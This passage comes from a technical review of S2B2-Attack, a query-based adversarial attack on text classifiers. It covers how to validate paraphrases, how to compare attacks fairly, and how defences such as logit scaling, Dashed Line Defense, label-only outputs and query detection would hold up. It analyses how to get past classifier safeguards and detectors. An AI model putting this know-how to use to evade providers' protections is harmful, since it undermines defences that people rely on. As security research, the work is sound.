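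*LBA* also used GPT-4o as a judge. On AG News, GPT-4o gave the original label to 87% of the texts altered by the paper's own attack, close to its 89% accuracy on unaltered texts, but it rated only 16% of the altered texts as fully understandable.

### SPARTA's test of automatic judges

Language models are cheaper than volunteers, but Zinkovich and colleagues found that they accepted too many bad paraphrases. The researchers labelled 310 pairs by hand, each containing an original question about an image and a reworded version from SPARTA or another attack, and had two language models judge the same pairs with three prompts. With Prompt 1, the model answers yes or no. With Prompts 2 and 3, it sees ten examples and gives a score from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as acceptance.

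Precision is the share of accepted pairs that are valid according to the human labels, and recall is the share of valid pairs that the model accepts. The filters reject rewordings that change capitalisation or final punctuation, or whose embeddings have a cosine similarity below 0.825 with the original's.

| Judge | Prompt | Precision | Recall | Precision with filters | Recall with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
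| Qwen3 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron | 1 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron | 2 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron | 3 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Without filters, about half of the paraphrases that Qwen3 accepted were invalid. The recall figures imply that 111 of the 310 pairs were valid. Zinkovich and colleagues chose prompt 3 with the filters for their experiments. With that combination, Qwen3 accepted about 140 pairs, of which 94 were valid. Nemotron was more precise but missed more than a third of the valid pairs.

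Some of the accepted texts describe things so indirectly that the reader has to guess what they are. One replaced "the sauce" with a long description of something on the plate that was neither the main ingredient nor the garnish, and it could have meant sauce, oil or dressing.

Precision may be better on typical output than in these figures, because Zinkovich and colleagues deliberately sampled pairs with the top score and included 60 very long rewordings. Some of the model's errors may also concern format rather than meaning, because their rules on punctuation were strict. But they labelled the pairs themselves and chose the 0.825 threshold on the same pairs, so the filters may improve precision somewhat less on new data.

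Their scoring method also favours the judge's mistakes. For each original question, they keep the accepted paraphrase that damages the segmentation most, and a wrongly accepted question about a different object is likely to do a lot of damage. The same would happen in text classification if a researcher used a model to approve the candidates and then kept the one with the lowest margin loss.

### A fair comparison

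In a latent-space attack, larger moves, wider noise or a weaker similarity penalty make both the classifier's answer and the correct label more likely to change. Suppose three settings have success rates of 30%, 60% and 90%, and the original label is still right for 95%, 75% and 40% of the successful texts. The valid success rates, which count only texts that keep their original label, are then 29%, 45% and 36%, so the second setting is the best even though the third has the highest success rate.

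To compare attacks fairly, researchers should hold them to the same similarity threshold. Applying the threshold uses no queries, because the attacker can discard texts that fall below it before submitting them. A shared threshold would probably increase S2B2-Attack's lead on Yelp, where its texts were much closer to the originals than those of the other attacks. Average similarity can mislead, though, because it usually covers only successful texts, and an attack that succeeds only on easy texts may need to change very little. For this reason, *LBA* leaves attacks with much lower success rates out of its quality comparison.

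The threshold also has to match the type of edit. Morris and colleagues' threshold of 0.98 suited synonym swaps but would reject nearly every full paraphrase. For sentence-level attacks, researchers would need new human ratings to find the score at which people agree that the meaning is the same.

Morris and colleagues also showed that the rules for accepting altered text affect which search appears better. TextFooler had originally reported a higher success rate than the genetic algorithm, but it accepted swapped words with a similarity as low as 0.5, while the genetic algorithm required 0.75. When both searches followed the same rules on movie-review sentences, the genetic algorithm did slightly better, with success rates of 95.0% against 91.1% under loose rules and 12.0% against 10.6% under strict ones. However, under the strict rules it used 4,432 queries per text, while TextFooler's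 search used 27. A fair comparison therefore also needs a fixed query budget that includes any queries used to choose the final text.

People should then label the altered texts without seeing the originals. Mixing in unaltered texts would show how often the annotators make mistakes anyway. Separately, annotators can compare both versions side by side and judge whether they mean the same thing. The sample has to be fairly large. With 100 successful texts per attack, the difference between two attacks' shares of valid texts has a standard error of up to seven percentage points, and halving that takes 400 texts per attack.

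## How altered or withheld probabilities affect the attack

S2B2-Attack's only information about the classifier is the class probabilities it returns, and Moraffah and Liu tested the attack only on classifiers that returned unaltered probabilities. A provider could instead add noise to the probabilities, alter them without changing the top label, or return only the label. Most research on these defences uses images, so their effect on a text attack must be inferred largely from the NES formula.

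### Noise in the losses

Suppose each loss contains independent noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $v$. NES multiplies each loss by $\varepsilon/\sigma$ and averages over $n$ samples, so the noise adds an error to each coordinate of the estimated gradient, with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{v}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}$$

With $v = 1$ and S2B2-Attack's settings of $\sigma = 1$ and $n = 20$, this is 0.22. Over 32 coordinates, the error vector has a length of about 1.3.

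Even with exact losses, the error in NES's gradient estimate is larger than the error the noise adds. If the loss is linear and has a standard deviation of 2 between samples, the true gradient has a length of 2, and the error from drawing only 20 samples has a length of about 2.5. The two errors are independent, so their squares add, and the noise raises the total error only to about 2.8.

Either quadrupling the number of samples or doubling the spread would halve the error from the noise. A wider spread makes the losses differ more while the noise stays the same, but it also produces texts less like the original.

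The table shows the cosine between the estimated and true gradients for this linear loss. The last column is for all 50 iterations combined, assuming the gradient stays the same throughout the search.

| Noise $v$ | One iteration (20 queries) | Whole search (1,000 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.74 |

To seriously disrupt the search, the noise has to be several times larger than the real differences between the samples' losses.

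### Random noise inside the classifier

In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) add Gaussian noise to every image before classifying it. They find that the protection depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's spread. When both were 0.01, an NES attack almost never failed. Widening the attacker's spread can itself weaken the attack. On ImageNet, increasing it from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

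This ratio suggests that a little noise would barely hinder S2B2-Attack. In image attacks, a little noise can hide the small differences in loss between nearly identical pictures. S2B2-Attack compares different texts, whose losses may differ by whole units.

A defender can't add a small amount of noise to a word, and randomly replacing words can change the classifier's answer. Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) therefore add noise to the numbers that pass between the classifier's layers in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*. Their defence, AdvFooler, needs no retraining, and they report a negligible effect on accuracy and nearly state-of-the-art robustness on two text datasets.

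AdvFooler's theory concerns attacks that rank words or phrases by importance. In the earlier TextFooler example, the probability of positive fell to 0.70 without "friendly" and to 0.75 without "tasty". If each returned probability had noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the two words would swap ranks about a quarter of the time. For a review with a probability of 0.90, the same noise changes the margin loss by only about 0.6, which would lower the NES cosine from 0.62 to 0.60. Good results against word-ranking attacks are therefore weak evidence of protection against NES.

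### Random Logit Scaling

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits by a new positive random number $m$ for each query, which leaves the top label unchanged. The margin loss $L$ is a difference between logits, so it becomes $mL$. If a review's original probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the classifier returns 0.75 and 0.25 when $m = 0.5$, and 0.988 and 0.012 when $m = 2$.

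The hidden-feature defence comes from *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023), which tested it only on images but included NES among the attacks. The table gives NES's success rates with up to 10,000 queries per image. The first three classifiers use CIFAR-10 and the last uses ImageNet.

| Defence | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | WideResNet | ResNet-50 | Largest accuracy loss |
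|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.0% | 100% | 99.3% | – |
| Input noise (0.02) | 88.4% | 88.8% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 3.95 points |
| Noise in hidden features | 84.9% | 75.3% | 94.6% | 79.6% | 2.99 points |
| Noise in logits | 87.4% | 79.7% | 92.0% | 78.4% | 2.2 points |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 79.4% | 55.1% | 79.6% | 57.8% | 0 |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 73.0% | 47.1% | 79.6% | 56.9% | 0 |

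NES still succeeded against random scaling on roughly half to four-fifths of the images. With the wider range, it did better on all four classifiers than Square Attack, a random search that is normally much more efficient but succeeded on only 22% to 49% of the images. This is probably because NES averages 30 or 60 samples before each step, while Square Attack accepts or rejects a change after a single comparison. However, the defence made NES need more queries. On ResNet-18, its average per success rose from 347 to 1,389, more than S2B2-Attack's whole budget.

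For a text attack, the noise from random scaling is proportional to the loss, so it shrinks as the loss approaches zero. With $m$ between 0.5 and 10, an average loss of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, the NES cosine would fall from 0.62 to about 0.38. A misclassified text still has a loss of zero, whatever the value of $m$.

Dashtbani and colleagues also tested an attacker who averages ten outputs for the same query. Averaging raised Square Attack's success rate from 40% to 55% against scaling between 0.5 and 10, and from 57% to 83% against the weaker input-noise setting. They acknowledge that enough repeated queries could remove the effect of the randomness.

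### Dashed Line Defense

Some defences alter the scores by a fixed rule, so averaging the scores from repeated queries doesn't help. One such defence, AAA, reshapes the loss so that real progress often looks like a setback. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) found that an attack adapted to AAA reduced one classifier's accuracy to 41.5%, compared with 61.7% under the standard attack.

Their replacement divides the margin loss into intervals of length $\tau$ and gives each interval two branches. In the first interval, a true loss $L$ becomes one of

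$$h\tau + (1-h)L \qquad \text{or} \qquad h\tau - hL$$

A better text gets a lower altered loss on the first branch but a higher one on the second, and the branches alternate over many narrow bands of $L$. With the published settings of $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, true losses of 2.20, 2.10 and 1.50 become 3.34, 1.17 and 2.85. The attacker would therefore choose the text with a true loss of 2.10 over the better one at 1.50.

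Fu and colleagues tested the defence only on ImageNet and only against versions of Square Attack, with 2,500 queries per image. Without the defence, the standard attack reduced the accuracy of three classifiers to between 1.6% and 15.1%. With the defence, their accuracy under the same attack stayed between 72% and 91%. The strongest of four attack variants reduced it to between 61% and 81%. That variant left undefended classifiers with accuracies of 58% to 78%, so the defence works mainly by forcing the attacker to use a weaker search.

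NES wasn't among the attacks, but the formula suggests that this defence would affect it more than random scaling would. Suppose the losses average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and treat the choice of branch as a coin toss. On average, the altered loss rises by 0.2 for each unit of true loss, while switching between branches adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.6. This is equivalent to noise with a standard deviation of about 8 in the true loss, and it lowers the cosine for 20 samples from 0.62 to 0.10. The effect would be smaller if the losses fell on both sides of an interval's edge, where the altered loss jumps.

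### Gradient Confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that alters the probabilities so that the gradient an attacker would infer from them points away from the true one. The defence keeps the top label and limits the total change in the probabilities. The paper tests it only on images and not against NES. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with a limit of 1,000 queries, it reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99% to 31%, while random scaling reduced it to 47%. On a vision transformer, AAA did slightly better than Gradient Confusion against Square Attack (27% against 34%), but when the attacks were adapted to each defence, their highest success rate was 30% against Gradient Confusion, 36% against random scaling and 41% against AAA.

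In ten CIFAR-10 examples, the false direction differed from the true one by an average of about 25 to 28 degrees. This is smaller than the sampling error of NES with 20 samples in 32 dimensions, which is 52 degrees (a cosine of 0.62). But a consistent bias remains over many iterations, whereas sampling errors partly cancel.

Gradient Confusion would also be the hardest of the three 2026 defences to transfer to text. Random Logit Scaling and Dashed Line Defense change only the classifier's output, so a provider could apply them unchanged to a text classifier. Gradient Confusion needs derivatives with respect to the input, which for text would mean the word embeddings. S2B2-Attack searches the autoencoder's latent space instead, where a direction that is misleading for the embeddings may not be misleading.

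### The cost to other users

Input noise can change the predicted label, which reduces accuracy somewhat. Altering only the scores keeps the label, and so the accuracy, unchanged, but makes the scores less useful. One measure of this is calibration error, the gap between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. On ResNet-18, random scaling by a factor between 0.5 and 10 raised the average calibration error from 2.7% to 4.0%, and the stronger input-noise setting raised it to 4.5%.

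A single returned confidence can be much further from the true one. Suppose a company sends reviews to a person whenever the classifier's confidence is below 0.8. A review with a true confidence of 0.6 should go to a person, but with random scaling by a factor between 0.5 and 10, it would pass the threshold 69% of the time. Dashed Line Defense can return a confidence of about 0.86 for a review that the classifier is almost undecided about.

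Gradient Confusion changes the probabilities most. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the absolute changes to a picture's probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scaling. For a two-label classifier, a total change of 0.58 could turn 0.90 and 0.10 into 0.61 and 0.39. The average exceeds the stated limit of 0.5, possibly because the method rescales the probabilities after applying the limit. Gradient Confusion adds about 15% to the time per query.

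### Returning only labels

Rounding is a milder way to withhold information. If a two-label classifier returns probabilities to two decimals, every correct-label probability above 0.995 becomes 1.00, so the attacker can't distinguish between margin losses above 5.3. Near a probability of 0.60, rounding changes the loss by at most about 0.02. Rounding therefore hides progress on texts classified with the highest confidence but hardly affects the last part of the search.

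If the provider returns only labels, the attacker can set the loss to 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The expected loss is then the probability that a sample gets the correct label, which still has a gradient because it changes smoothly as the mean moves. But a batch in which every sample gets the same label doesn't show which way to move the mean. A batch of 20 contains no success 82% of the time if 1% of samples fool the classifier, and 36% of the time if 5% do.

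NES amounts to random sampling until a batch contains a misclassified text, because no earlier batch gives it a direction. An attacker who wants any misclassified text can then stop, and continuing is only useful for finding one more faithful to the original. Even then, if 5% of samples succeed and only one direction matters, the estimate from a batch with one success has a cosine similarity of only about 0.35 with that direction.

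S2B2-Attack's similarity penalty makes the problem worse. The attacker computes BERTScore without the classifier, so the penalty still differs between samples that all get the correct label. The mean then moves towards texts more like the original, which may take it away from any misclassified text.

Nobody appears to have published a test of NES on text with labels alone. The nearest evidence is Ni and colleagues' cross-entropy attack, which was far less successful without class probabilities. Withholding or altering these probabilities doesn't stop attacks designed to use only labels. Dashtbani and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both acknowledge that their defences offer little or no protection against such attacks.

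### Detecting the queries

A provider can also detect an attack from its queries, because the attacker submits many versions of one input. *Blacklight* (2020) describes an earlier system, Stateful Detection, that converts each image into a vector and flags it as suspicious if it is unusually close to several recent queries. Stateful Detection worked only on small images and cleared its memory after each detection. In *Blacklight*'s tests, it caught only a small share of an attack's queries, so an attacker with several accounts could continue. Qin and colleagues add that the provider must store and search a long history to catch an attacker who waits a long time between queries.

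Moraffah and Liu claim that defences based on query counts would not recognise S2B2-Attack, because it needs about as many queries as word-level attacks, which they say such defences can't detect. They cite no study showing that word-level attacks escape these defences, and they did not run a detector on their own attack.

The inference is weak even if word-level attacks escape detection, because a detector like the one above compares the content of the queries. Paraphrases share fewer exact words than texts that differ by one or two word swaps, which may help them avoid a detector that matches wording. But S2B2-Attack's published examples keep rare details such as full names, and up to 1,000 reviews about the same cappuccino would stand out to a detector that compares meaning. Nearby latent vectors can also decode to the same sentence, so the attack may submit exact duplicates. Only a test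 on realistic traffic that also measures the false alarm rate could show how often a detector would catch the attack.

### Adversarial training

The defences described so far make the classifier's mistakes harder to find but don't remove them. Adversarial training tries to remove them by adding correctly labelled adversarial texts to the training data. Hoang and colleagues say that adversarial training methods make text classifiers more robust without much loss of accuracy, while Fu and colleagues, writing mainly about images, say that they reduce accuracy and often generalise poorly to new attacks. The earlier results from TextGrad and HotFlip show that both outcomes are possible for text.

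Training on S2B2-Attack's texts might help a classifier handle whole-sentence rewording, but Moraffah and Liu didn't try it. Fitting distributions once for 100,000 training texts would take up to 100 million decoded texts and as many queries. The distributions would also go out of date as the classifier changed during training. A provider could reduce the work by attacking only a sample of the texts or by reusing old distributions, though old distributions might target weaknesses that the classifier no longer has.

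A more serious problem is that the original labels may no longer be correct for many of the apparently successful adversarial texts. Training the classifier on those texts with their original labels would teach it to make mistakes, so someone would have to check the texts first.

A lower attack success rate after training doesn't prove that the classifier has improved. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found that badly calibrated text classifiers can seem robust because their scores interfere with the attacker's search. For example, a classifier that returns almost exactly 1 and 0 for every text hides the attacker's progress much as rounding does. They recommend rescaling the classifier's confidence before measuring its robustness, and show that adjusting this scale during training can produce real gains in robustness.
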